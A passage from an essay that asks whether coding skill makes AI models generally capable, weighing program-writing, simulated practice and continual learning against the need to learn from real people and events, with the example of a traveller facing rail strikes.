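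### Is coding a general tool?

A good reply to the worry about specialisation is that even if a model is unusually good at coding, coding is an unusually general skill. A model that lacks a calculator can write one, a model that reacts too slowly can write a script that reacts for it, and a model that needs practice may be able to write its own practice environment. In principle, a model could write the program that gives its successor continual learning. Reed and Patel both say the AI companies plan to automate AI research first, then have the automated researchers solve the remaining problems.

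SMITH is good evidence for the modest version of this reply. Writing programs helped its model with ten types of puzzle it had never practised, and also with tables. The improvement reflects more than one narrow skill, because the model had to find the general method behind each set of examples.

But a program helps only when the model can work out what it should do and there is a way to check whether it works. The solved examples in SMITH's puzzles provide both. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could write whatever code they needed, but the original authors still rejected their research. An agent can write a practice version of a negotiation, but it has to invent the other side. Reed argues that such practice can't replace the real thing, because nobody knows in advance what customers, voters or rivals will do. He prepares for weeks before each twelve-hour session of a board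 game, and says his plans are worthless within five minutes.

Reed may understate what models can learn from simulation. A simulation can teach useful habits without predicting a particular rival, as flight simulators do for pilots, and models can test what they learn there when they do real work. Silver and Sutton's proposal that systems learn from the consequences of their actions in the world would provide this check. It requires the system to act outside the simulator and remember what happened, so coding would help with continual learning but not replace it.

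A good coding model could take minutes to write the traveller a program that checks the railway's announcements for strikes. It could test the program on old announcements, where the right answers are known. But the model can't learn from those announcements whether she would rather take a bus, leave a day early or cancel the trip. It can find out only by asking her or by remembering what she did last time.
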